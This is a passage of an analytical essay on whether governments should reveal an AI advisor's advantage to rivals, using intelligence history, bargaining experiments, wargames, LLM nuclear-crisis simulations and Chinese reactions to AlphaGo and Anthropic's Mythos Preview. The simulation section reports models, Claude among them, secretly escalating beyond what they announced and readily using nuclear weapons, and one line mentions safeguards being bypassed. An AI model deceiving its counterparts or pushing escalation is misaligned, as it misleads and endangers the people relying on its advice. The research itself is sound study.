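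*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, hid from both the United States and Germany how Britain had first intercepted the telegram. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico in an older code, with a new date and heading. Hall got a copy of this second version from a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. Britain could then tell the Americans that it had obtained the telegram in Mexico, and Germany would probably suspect the same.

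The American government added its own cover story. It retrieved the coded telegram from the Western Union office in Washington and had an American official in London decode it with Room 40's keys. President Woodrow Wilson could then truthfully say that his own people had obtained and decoded it. Newspapers published the text on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted it was real, and the United States declared war about five weeks later. It would probably have joined eventually anyway, because German submarines were sinking American ships.

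The deception worked on German investigators. They thought codebreakers were unlikely to have produced a text without gaps, even in the place names. They also reasoned that Americans with a stolen codebook would have published the telegram's serial number to prove that it was genuine. The American secretary of state had also told the Senate that explaining how he got the telegram would endanger lives. The investigators concluded that someone had probably betrayed the text, and they looked for a traitor among the dozen officials who could have opened the file in Washington.

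Room 40's role stayed secret for the rest of the war, but its advantage didn't last much longer. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) reports that German diplomats came to the Paris Peace Conference with new ciphers that Britain couldn't break, and links the change to the publicity about the telegram. In 1925 Hall, by then retired, let an American lawyer copy 264 decoded German messages for a lawsuit about wartime sabotage. The German government received them in 1927 and within weeks began urgent work on better ciphers. According to the NSA history, this disclosure led to improvements to the Enigma machine that Germany used in the Second World War. That claim rests largely on timing, and in 1923 Winston Churchill had already described Britain's use of a captured German naval codebook.

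The cover story worked because it gave Germany no reason to think that Britain had an advantage. This suited Britain, which was trying to influence the US government rather than frighten Germany. A government that wants its AI advisor to deter a rival can't hide the advisor so completely, because the rival has to believe that the advisor exists and gives the government an advantage.

### The Arcos affair

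Ten years later Britain was much less careful. On 12 May 1927 police raided the London offices of the Soviet trade delegation and Arcos, a Soviet trading company, looking for a stolen military document. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin admitted to Parliament on 24 May that they had not found it (Hansard, 1927). The police had found other evidence of espionage and propaganda, but Baldwin wanted to prove that the Soviet government itself was responsible so he could justify breaking off relations.

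Baldwin quoted Soviet telegrams that British codebreakers had read. Soviet diplomats had denied any connection with Mikhail Borodin, a Russian adviser to the Chinese Nationalists. Baldwin read out a telegram from Moscow, including its date, that ordered Borodin to take his instructions directly from there. While reading another telegram, he remarked that one word was missing, which strongly hinted that the text had come from codebreakers. He never said how the government had obtained the telegrams, but the Soviets could compare his quotations with their own files.

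Members of Parliament then asked the government to publish more. The former prime minister David Lloyd George wanted the documents printed in full, including the headings that would indicate where they came from, and Baldwin promised to publish at least the one he had quoted in part. Hansard's *Russian Documents (Command Paper 2874)* records that on 1 June the foreign secretary gave out the Borodin telegram's number and signature, and a paragraph the government had left out. A government that published a few of its AI advisor's forecasts might face similar pressure. Sceptics would ask which forecasts it had left out and what information the advisor had at the time, and the answers would also help the rival.

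Moscow switched to one-time pads, which encode each message with random numbers that are never reused. Codebreakers can't solve them if the users follow the rules. Britain almost immediately lost access to the most important Soviet diplomatic messages, in exchange for a public justification for breaking off relations, which it could have done anyway. University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* notes that fears of war between the two countries increased, although the raid and the diplomatic break probably contributed more to this than the telegrams did.

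### The Korean airliner tapes

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Listening stations in northern Japan had recorded the Soviet pilots. While Moscow was still denying that it had shot the plane down, the Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, decided to release his country's tape. The Washington Post's *Japan Discloses Soviet Dialogue on Downed Jet* (1984) says the release did serious damage to Japanese intelligence. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, played the tape there and answered the Soviet denials point by point.

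The Soviet Union then admitted shooting down the airliner but said the plane had been spying. President Ronald Reagan called the attack a massacre, and his administration accused Moscow of knowingly killing civilians. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that American intelligence soon found the story was more complicated. The tape proved that a pilot had destroyed a target, but whether his commanders knew it was an airliner was a matter of judgement.

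Revealing the tape of intercepted radio calls did little harm to the United States' position against the Soviet Union. Green and Long suggest that the ability to intercept such calls was useful but not unique, and that the Soviet air defence forces were too resistant to change to overhaul their communications. NSA's *Back in Time* (2006) confirms that the Soviets already knew roughly what American listeners could do and learned nothing new.

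Japan's codebreaking agency suffered more because the publicity exposed its secret work with the Americans. It received new instructions that restricted its help in later cases, and the damage lasted at least until the end of the Cold War. A state's AI advisor might also rely on intelligence from allies, who could become less willing to share it if a demonstration exposed their role.

### Passing secrets to a third party

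A government can sometimes use a secret without publishing it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) study governments that learn of another country's violation of international rules but stay silent to protect their sources. These governments can instead share what they know with an international organisation, if it is able to keep the information secret.

Suppose a spy tells a government that another country is enriching uranium at a hidden site. Publishing the report might get the spy killed. If the government instead gives the location to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in confidence, inspectors can ask to visit the site, take samples and base any accusation on what they find. The accused country may guess that someone tipped off the inspectors, but it won't necessarily know who or how.

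Carnegie and Carson find that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell, though other changes may also have contributed. However, the countries that supply the intelligence gain some influence over the agency, and the secrecy conflicts with its commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, similarly accepts that sharing is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to verifying arms control.

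Discretion can also prevent alarm. In another article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations often weakens international rules, because it shows governments that cheating is more common than they thought and makes each violation look more threatening to other countries. A government that publicly revealed a rival's secret AI programme might therefore encourage others to start their own.

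An outside tester could play a similar role for AI advisors by confirming an advisor's quality without revealing its methods. IAEA inspectors can act on a tip whether or not the suspected country believes it, but deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so the rival would have to trust the tester.

### Publishing Russia's plans for Ukraine

In October 2021 American intelligence officials told President Joe Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine from several directions and seize Kyiv. Biden wanted to deter the attack and unite NATO, and he first sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow. Burns laid out the American assessment to Vladimir Putin by phone and warned him of the consequences of invading. Massicot (2023) recounts that Burns also told Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's closest advisers, that the United States knew about the plan. Patrushev didn't discuss the invasion,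 but Burns took his look to mean that he thought the Russian army could achieve what it wanted.

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes how the White House arranged for the Washington Post to receive a declassified document and satellite photographs on 3 December 2021. They showed that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. In January, Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow wanted to install as Ukraine's leader. On 18 February, Biden said that the invasion would come within a week, and it began on the 24th.

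The United States published what it believed Russia would do but not how it knew. Officials proposed material for release, and the intelligence agencies removed anything that could identify a source. Anyone could check part of the story against commercial satellite photographs of the Russian troops. Murrett (2023) quotes Burns calling the disclosures effective and carefully calibrated to protect sources, though Burns had helped carry them out.

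Outsiders can't tell how much access the United States lost through the disclosures. Jones warns that every released report identifies a person or organisation under surveillance, which allows the adversary to tighten its security. But the United States still had an intelligence advantage after nearly twelve weeks of publicity. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that on 22 February American officials showed Ukraine's foreign minister exactly where Russian tanks were warming their engines.

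Many allies remained unconvinced, although they could see the same troops. Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, said France and the United States differed over what Putin intended. French and German officials thought he was bluffing, because the force seemed too small to occupy Ukraine. Some also remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. American and British officials often couldn't reveal where their most sensitive evidence came from, so they had to ask allies to take their word for it.

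Of the four cases, the warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine are the most like revealing an AI advisor's work. Satellite photographs showed the troops, but the claim that Putin would use them was a judgement, and even friendly governments rejected it. A rival would have even more reason to reject an unwelcome forecast, since it might suspect a trick.

The disclosures also had aims that didn't require everyone to believe them. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that they sped up talks on sanctions and were meant to make people suspicious of any attack Russia might stage as an excuse. According to Jones, after a month of briefings the doubtful NATO members still disagreed with the assessment but agreed to start planning in case it was right. An AI advisor's forecasts might help a government prepare its allies in the same way, even if its rival wasn't impressed.

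### Why exposure did not stop the invasion

The United States proved that it knew Russia's plan to invade Ukraine and warned Putin privately and publicly, but he invaded anyway. This doesn't show that disclosure can never deter, because proof can prevent a war only if it changes a belief that the decision to fight depends on. Putin's decision seems to have depended on how hard Ukraine would fight and how the West would respond. The disclosures revealed little about the first and couldn't settle the second.

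A Western intelligence service obtained Russian estimates suggesting that only 10% of Ukrainians would resist an invasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia's leaders were willing to invade if they saw more than a 60% chance of a quick victory, and that they put the chance at 90%. If losing surprise had lowered their estimate to 80%, they would still have invaded. But if the real chance was 30%, convincing evidence of Ukraine's strength might have stopped them.

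Washington had no such evidence to offer, because it had made a similar mistake. It had much better information about Russia's plan than about whether the plan would work. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, later said that officials had expected Russia to take Kyiv in a couple of weeks. Taipei Times attributes part of the error to American reliance on the Russian army's inflated reports. Some of the European services that wrongly dismissed the invasion were right that Russia couldn't easily take Kyiv and install a puppet government.

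Better judgement might have helped more by changing American policy than by impressing Putin. In November 2021 Oleksii Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and officials firmly refused. He compared their attitude to pitying a neighbour who is about to die of cancer but not offering him expensive medicine. An AI advisor that had correctly predicted Ukraine's resistance could have given Washington a reason to send the weapons sooner. Putin would have found the weapons harder to dismiss than the prediction, which he might have taken for a bluff.

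Putin also doubted Western unity. According to Jones, he expected Germany's change of chancellor, France's coming election and Britain's economic troubles to distract their governments. Europe depended on Russian gas, and Russia had built up financial reserves to withstand sanctions. The United States did not send troops to defend Ukraine, so its threats were mainly economic penalties and help for the Ukrainians. Exposing the invasion plan helped to organise those penalties, but it couldn't prove beforehand that Europe would bear the cost of imposing them.

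Putin may also have had a preventive motive. Burns left Moscow thinking that Putin believed he was losing his chance to control Ukraine. If so, Putin might still have had a reason to attack soon even if the disclosures had corrected every mistake about the balance of forces. Some NATO officials worried at the time about provoking him, but there is no good evidence that the disclosures hastened the invasion.

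It isn't clear when Putin decided to go to war. Some CIA analysts later pointed to the first half of 2020, and Burns believed by November 2021 that Putin had decided. The Intercept (2022) reported an American assessment that he had waited until almost the last minute. If he decided early, the disclosures had to reverse a settled policy, which is harder than discouraging an undecided government. If he decided late, he had already seen weeks of accurate disclosures, which would be stronger evidence against disclosure as a deterrent.

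It is also easy to credit a warning with deterring a rival who has only postponed an attack. In April 2021, after an earlier Russian build-up, Biden phoned Putin, raised his concerns and proposed a summit. Russia soon announced that its exercises were over, and American officials thought they had defused the crisis. If Putin had already chosen war, as the Taipei Times investigation suggests, he had only delayed it. The Independent wrote in February 2022 that people might argue for years over whether the later disclosures had delayed or limited the invasion.

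Ukraine is therefore good evidence that proving knowledge of a rival's plan may not be enough to stop it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a state could prove that the plan would fail. For that proof to deter a rival, the rival would have to trust its opponent's judgement over its own, and even Putin's own officials had trouble challenging his judgement. At a televised meeting three days before the invasion, his foreign intelligence chief, who reportedly had information that contradicted the official view, stammered and then agreed with him. Dmitry Kozak, his chief negotiator on Ukraine, told him that an invasion would be a disaster, but Putin ordered it anyway.

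The CIA's accurate warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine improved its reputation among allied services, which may make its next warning easier to believe. But a future adversary could be less convinced, because the CIA also wrongly expected Russia to win quickly.

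## Experiments, exercises and simulated crises

Experimenters can put people into small artificial disputes and change one feature at a time, which is impossible with historical cases such as the American disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine. No published experiment appears to vary whether a state reveals an AI advantage to its rival, so the evidence comes from tests of the two mechanisms behind the choice, private information and shifting power.

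### What people infer from an opponent's moves

In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) had 96 university students play a game modelled on an international crisis. In each pair, the challenger could leave things as they were, which gave both players zero points, or make a challenge. The defender could then concede or resist. If the defender conceded, the challenger gained 0.5 points and the defender lost 0.3. If the defender resisted, the challenger could back down or fight. If the challenger backed down, the defender gained 0.5 points and the challenger lost either 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the session. If the challenger fought, each player received 0.5 points plus a private number that averaged zero and represented that player's strength.

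After each move, the players estimated their opponent's private number and earned money for accuracy. In theory, defenders should learn nothing from a challenge when the penalty for backing down is small, because even weak players gain by bluffing. They should therefore estimate the challenger's strength at 0. When the penalty is large, they should estimate it at 0.94. The students' estimates averaged 0.58 when the penalty was small and 0.77 when it was large. They treated the riskier challenge as a sign of greater strength, but the difference was much smaller than the theory predicts. Their estimates were still close to the truth, partly because some weak players didn't bluff even when the penalty was small.

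The students inferred too little from their opponents' restraint. In the sessions where backing down carried a large penalty, players who declined to challenge had an average strength of −1.87, but their opponents estimated it at −1.44. Defenders who conceded averaged −1.88, and challengers estimated −1.36. About a third of the estimates after a concession were exactly zero, as if the students had learned nothing from it.

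This matters for ambiguity because, in models where offering proof has no downside, a state that offers none reveals its weakness. If leaders draw conclusions as cautiously as these students did, a government with mediocre AI advisors could stay silent and lose less than it would in the models. However, Tingley and Wang analyse players' beliefs, not how often they fought, so their results don't show whether better information prevents conflict.

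People may also believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If leaders react the same way, they will readily see a display of AI advisors as a threat and doubt any promise of restraint that comes with it. However, professional diplomats may read such signals better than the public does.

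Whether others believe a state's signal depends partly on the kind of cost it carries. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, compared four kinds using an online national sample of American adults. A state incurs sunk costs at once and can't recover them, while it incurs tied-hands costs only if it fails to follow through. Instalment costs fall due later, and reducible costs start at once but shrink if the state follows through. All four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when the costs were low.

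Training officers to fight with an AI advisor might be a reducible cost, because much of the money is wasted if the state never uses the advisor. Such training could show that the state is serious about using its advisor, but it wouldn't show that the advice is good.

### Fighting before power shifts

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested preventive war with 72 students, 36 in each of two treatments. In every period a rising player offered a declining player a share of a prize worth 1. The declining player could accept or fight. Fighting reduced each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize for the rest of the game. The declining player had a 0.7 chance of winning a fight in the first period and 0.3 after that, and both players knew this. After each period, the computer continued the game with probability 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other.

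The longer game made an early fight more attractive to the declining player. With a 0.7 chance of continuing, fighting at once was worth about 2.13 on average, while taking the entire first prize and accepting poor offers later was worth only about 1.56. With a 0.3 chance, fighting at once was worth 0.80 and the same bargain was worth 1.07, so a first offer of 0.73 should have been enough to prevent a fight.

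The students played against every possible partner, then repeated the full set of games. In the second set, declining players rejected the first offer and fought 63% of the time in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one. That difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it was much clearer for first offers of 0.7 or more, where the rates were 61% and 35%. In theory, the rates for all offers should have been 100% and zero. The rising players caused some of the extra fights in the shorter game by making first offers that averaged only 0.63.

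Experience made the players behave more as the theory predicts. In the first repetition, the overall rates were nearly the same in the longer game (54%) and the shorter one (55%). In a separate test of the longer game, students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games were about nine percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. If better strategic understanding does make people quicker to fight in this situation, a declining state's own AI advisor might recommend a preventive strike that its leaders would not otherwise have considered.

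Every pair in Tingley's experiment could see the shift in power coming, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one side hides the shift. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) studied private information and the commitment problem together in laboratory experiments. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but when power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference. The experiments could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that correcting a rival's mistakes about current AI advisors will do little good if the rival fears future ones.

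In another experiment on shifting power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising player's first offer was large enough. This supports Fearon's view that nuclear weapons make such wars less likely. It also suggests that a state should have a concession ready before it reveals a growing advantage, though this may be hard to arrange when its leaders have just learned how strong they are.

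### Officials facing a sudden AI lead

Unlike students bargaining over a few dollars, players in the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research institute, have to decide whether a claim about AI is true. According to Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. His figures imply about 13 players in each two-hour session. The players act as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of ten sessions in which 119 people, including senior government officials, dealt with an AI-generated virus.

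The scenario closest to revealing an AI advantage is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on it after six sessions. Players first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support.

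Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true before they could decide what to do. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

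These results suggest that a rival's response to a demonstration would depend heavily on whether it thought the advantage would last. But RAND didn't assign these beliefs to players at random, so players already inclined to confront China may also have been more likely to believe the advantage would last. The players also represented only the American side, so the sessions are much better evidence of how some Americans might react to a Chinese breakthrough than of how Chinese leaders would react to an American one.

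### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

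The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did so in 84% of its minor moves, but when it escalated to the lower nuclear levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had a record of its past behaviour but failed to adjust. A government that knows AI advisors can plan this kind of deception has reason to distrust a rival's reassurances, even if the rival has kept its promises for years.

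Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be anything from an alert to an attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time if the step was the actual use of nuclear weapons or something more extreme. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model made even a minimal concession. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once.

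Superior weapons didn't deter opponents that didn't expect them to be used. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear arsenal but lost every game against the other models, which had learned to predict its restraint. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of the time. A state that proves it has excellent AI advisors could likewise fail to deter a rival that doubts the state's leaders will act on the advice.

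Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict, but the evidence is thin. It comes from three games, each between two copies of the same model. The two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and fought a nuclear war that ended in seven turns. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other's threats, but their game lasted all 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini didn't believe each other's threats, yet they reached the nuclear level sooner than either of the other pairs.

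The results on preventive war need similar caution. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning favored acting before the chance disappeared. But the scenario text included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so that reasoning partly repeated the instructions.

The models' predictions matter more for anyone hoping to use past forecasts to prove an AI advisor's quality. Claude predicted its opponents' moves well in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness and lost when GPT-5.2 suddenly escalated. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before it lost to a nuclear attack, although random accidents in the game had made both attacks larger than GPT-5.2 intended. A good forecasting record from quiet years may therefore be weak evidence of how an advisor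 will perform in a crisis, when leaders start to behave differently.

Models also tended to escalate in earlier simulations. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found this in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found models more aggressive than American national security experts in a simulated crisis with China. He also cites a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggests that nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems back them, because people have less control. AI advisors wouldn't make threats more believable in this way, since people still make the decisions.

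*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Models asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

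*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a nuclear-armed country competing with a non-nuclear one for a resource, and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

This inconsistency makes an AI advisor's quality harder to demonstrate. One piece of excellent advice proves little if the same system might have answered differently a minute later, so a rival would want to see many answers to many questions. The inconsistency also makes the advisor harder to exploit, because a rival with a copy of the model can't be sure which answer the other side's leaders received.

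### How far students, officials and models resemble governments

Tingley sees no clear reason why people outside universities would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. Leaders have more experience of shifting power, so they might behave more as the theory predicts. But the students stood to lose only a few dollars, and they had no voters to answer to or office to lose. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over than its size, and Tingley's results don't imply that half of all real shifts in power lead to war.

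Officials know how governments work, and they can raise options that no experimenter thought of. But they also know their recommendations will have no consequences, and two hours is too short for allies, legislators or public opinion to constrain them as they would in a real crisis.

Models can play thousands of games, so researchers can easily test many variations. They are poor substitutes for leaders, who have shown a reluctance to use nuclear weapons that the models in Payne's games mostly lacked. The simulations are better evidence about AI advisors, because governments would be consulting similar systems. If both sides' advisors tend to recommend escalation, a demonstration meant to deter might lead to a worse crisis than either government would have chosen on its own.

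Students, officials and models all tended to become more aggressive when waiting looked likely to leave them worse off. If governments do the same, a rival's reaction to a demonstration may depend as much on how it expects its position to change as on the current advantage the demonstration proves.

### An experiment that would test disclosure

A simple bargaining game could test the choice directly. A rival demands part of a prize worth 100 points, and a leader either accepts or fights, which costs each of them 10 points. Half of the leaders, chosen at random, have a strong AI advisor. The rival's chance of winning a fight is 0.3 against a leader with the advisor and 0.6 against one without it. The leader knows which kind it is, and the experimenter randomly assigns each pair to one of three treatments:

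- **Ambiguity:** the rival knows only that half of all leaders have the advisor.
- **Partial demonstration:** the rival also sees whether the leader passed a test that every leader with the advisor passes and a quarter of the others pass by luck.
- **Disclosure:** the rival learns for certain whether the leader has the advisor and how it works, which raises the rival's chance against it from 0.3 to 0.4.

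A leader with the advisor expects 60 points from fighting, so it will accept a demand of up to 40. A leader without it will accept up to 70. Under ambiguity, a rival that cares only about its average score should demand 70. Half of the leaders would accept and the rest would fight, so the rival would average 45 points, compared with 40 from demanding 40, which every leader would accept. After a passed test, the chance that the leader has the advisor is 80%. Demanding 70 would then earn the rival only 30 points on average, so it should demand 40, and there should be no fight. Disclosure should also prevent a fight, but the rival could then demand 50 because it would know how to counter the advisor.

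With these numbers, a leader with the advisor expects 60 points from either ambiguity or a partial demonstration, and 50 from disclosure. Only ambiguity should lead to fighting. If real players fought as often after a passed test as under ambiguity, that would suggest partial demonstrations are less useful than the theory implies.

The experimenter should also run each treatment in a longer version of the game in which the advisor's advantage grows after the first round. The experimenter could set the payoffs so that a rival that knows the advantage will grow does best by fighting at once. Partial demonstration and disclosure would then probably cause some of the fights that they prevent in the short game.

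The main outcome would be the share of leaders with the advisor whose disputes end in a fight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, the experimenter would need about 170 such leaders in each treatment. Rivals should also state their chance of winning before making a demand and earn money for accuracy, as in Tingley and Wang's experiment. The experimenter could then tell whether a demonstration failed because the rival didn't believe it or because the rival believed it and fought anyway.

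A more realistic version would settle fights with a strategy game and give some leaders a real AI advisor. Before bargaining, rivals could see nothing of the advisor, see its record of wins, or practise against it. This would show how well people can judge an AI advisor's quality and how much they learn about beating it, both of which experimenters have to assume in the simpler game.

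## How rivals have responded to AI demonstrations so far

Foreign governments have closely watched demonstrations by AI companies, with far more at stake than in a laboratory game. No company said it wanted to deter a state, so these cases can't show whether demonstrations deter rivals. They are better evidence of what rivals learn from a demonstration and how quickly those rivals react.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

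In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at an event in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind presented that event as a chance to explore the game with leading players, not as a way to deter China.

The Chinese authorities forbade websites to stream the Wuzhen match live, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was already paying attention. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, reports that Lee's defeat led to high-level military seminars. PLA strategists concluded that AI could do the kind of complex analysis and planning that war requires, perhaps better than people, and might become integral to command decisions. Some expected fighting to become too fast for people to follow. Their conclusions concerned something close to an AI advisor, so AlphaGo is more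 relevant here than a drone demonstration would be.

Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese analysts saw DeepMind's abilities as American power. That evidence comes from Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation that uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao estimated AlphaGo's effect with the synthetic control method, which uses a weighted mix of comparison series that closely tracked the outcome before an event to estimate what would have happened without the event. PLA publications on military AI increased significantly after AlphaGo.

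This is the best evidence that a demonstration changed a rival's behaviour, but the method can't easily separate AlphaGo's effect from that of anything else that drew the PLA to AI at the same time, such as the general boom in the field. Publications also measure interest in AI rather than fighting ability.

China's cabinet completed an ambitious national AI development plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role, Quartz reported. Lee's defeat probably mattered more than Ke's, because Ke's came only about six weeks before the plan was finished. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to a wider economic strategy, in which China's leaders hoped that state direction would narrow the technological gap with the United States. China would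 probably have adopted a similar plan without the Go defeats, though perhaps later or with less urgency.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares the AlphaGo match with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that in 1957 convinced Americans that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. AlphaGo similarly suggested to Chinese leaders that they were behind in something important, but not that they were hopelessly behind. Kania notes that China already led the United States in AI papers and citations, and DeepMind had published AlphaGo's method in the journal *Nature*. By November 2017, CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, had described a PLA that wanted to overtake the American military in AI, not just match it.

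There is no evidence that AlphaGo made China abandon a challenge to the United States. The case also provides almost no evidence about preventive strikes, because nobody had a reason to attack DeepMind over a board game. It does provide evidence of the risk that a rival with the means to catch up will imitate what it sees.

### What Anthropic showed of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the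 flaw.

Anthropic announced what the model could do but did not release it to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The stated purpose was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, not to deter a state. But readers in Beijing had reason to notice Anthropic's statement, in the same announcement, that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

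This was a partial demonstration. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that already had patches. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will later let people confirm that Anthropic had the details at the time. Outsiders could check a sample of the model's work without getting the model or a list of usable attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

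Defenders with access learned much more than the public and put it to use quickly. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox version 150. An earlier Anthropic model had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148.

Each repair also slightly reduces the advantage, because nobody can exploit a fixed flaw. Much of the affected software is open source, so Chinese users can install the same fixes. Anthropic kept the ability to find new flaws, which is more valuable than knowing about any particular one.

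### How China reacted to Mythos

Chinese observers mostly believed the announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated early reactions, found few people loudly doubting the model's abilities, even though Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China and had withheld this one from almost everyone. A partial demonstration can therefore convince a rival quickly. It probably helped that software flaws are easier to check than strategic advice, because code meant to crash a machine either does so or doesn't.

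Belief in Mythos's capabilities led a representative of a Chinese think tank to press Anthropic officials, at a closed meeting in Singapore, to let China use the model. They refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing the New York Times, reports that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The request alarmed the White House National Security Council.

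Other Chinese analysts worried about being left out. ChinaTalk quotes the consulting firm IDC's analysts in China, who expected Anthropic's partners to improve their defences quickly while Chinese companies had to find the same flaws alone. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. The analysts feared that the gap between the two countries would widen and be difficult to close in the short term.

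By August, Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were drafting options in case Washington moved first, including sanctions on American AI companies. Sanctions would hardly hurt Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China, so they would mainly send a message. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that China wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Any response in espionage or cyber defence would probably be secret, so the published reaction may be the least important part of China's response.

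Chinese officials also judged the model by the company that made it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips out of China and has called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. An identical model from a friendlier company might have caused less alarm. Similarly, the small power in Baliga and Sjöström's analysis hides its weapons because revealing them could make others think worse of its intentions.

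The most forceful public reaction came from the United States itself. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Amazon had found a way around a model's safeguards. The White House also suspected that someone in China had gained access to Mythos, but it was unclear on what evidence, and Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. A government that has just learned how valuable a model is may worry more about losing it than about how rivals will respond.

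Much less is publicly known about Russia's reaction. The Glasswing announcement named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as state sponsors of cyberattacks, so Russia's government had as much reason as China's to pay attention.

### An attack published in full

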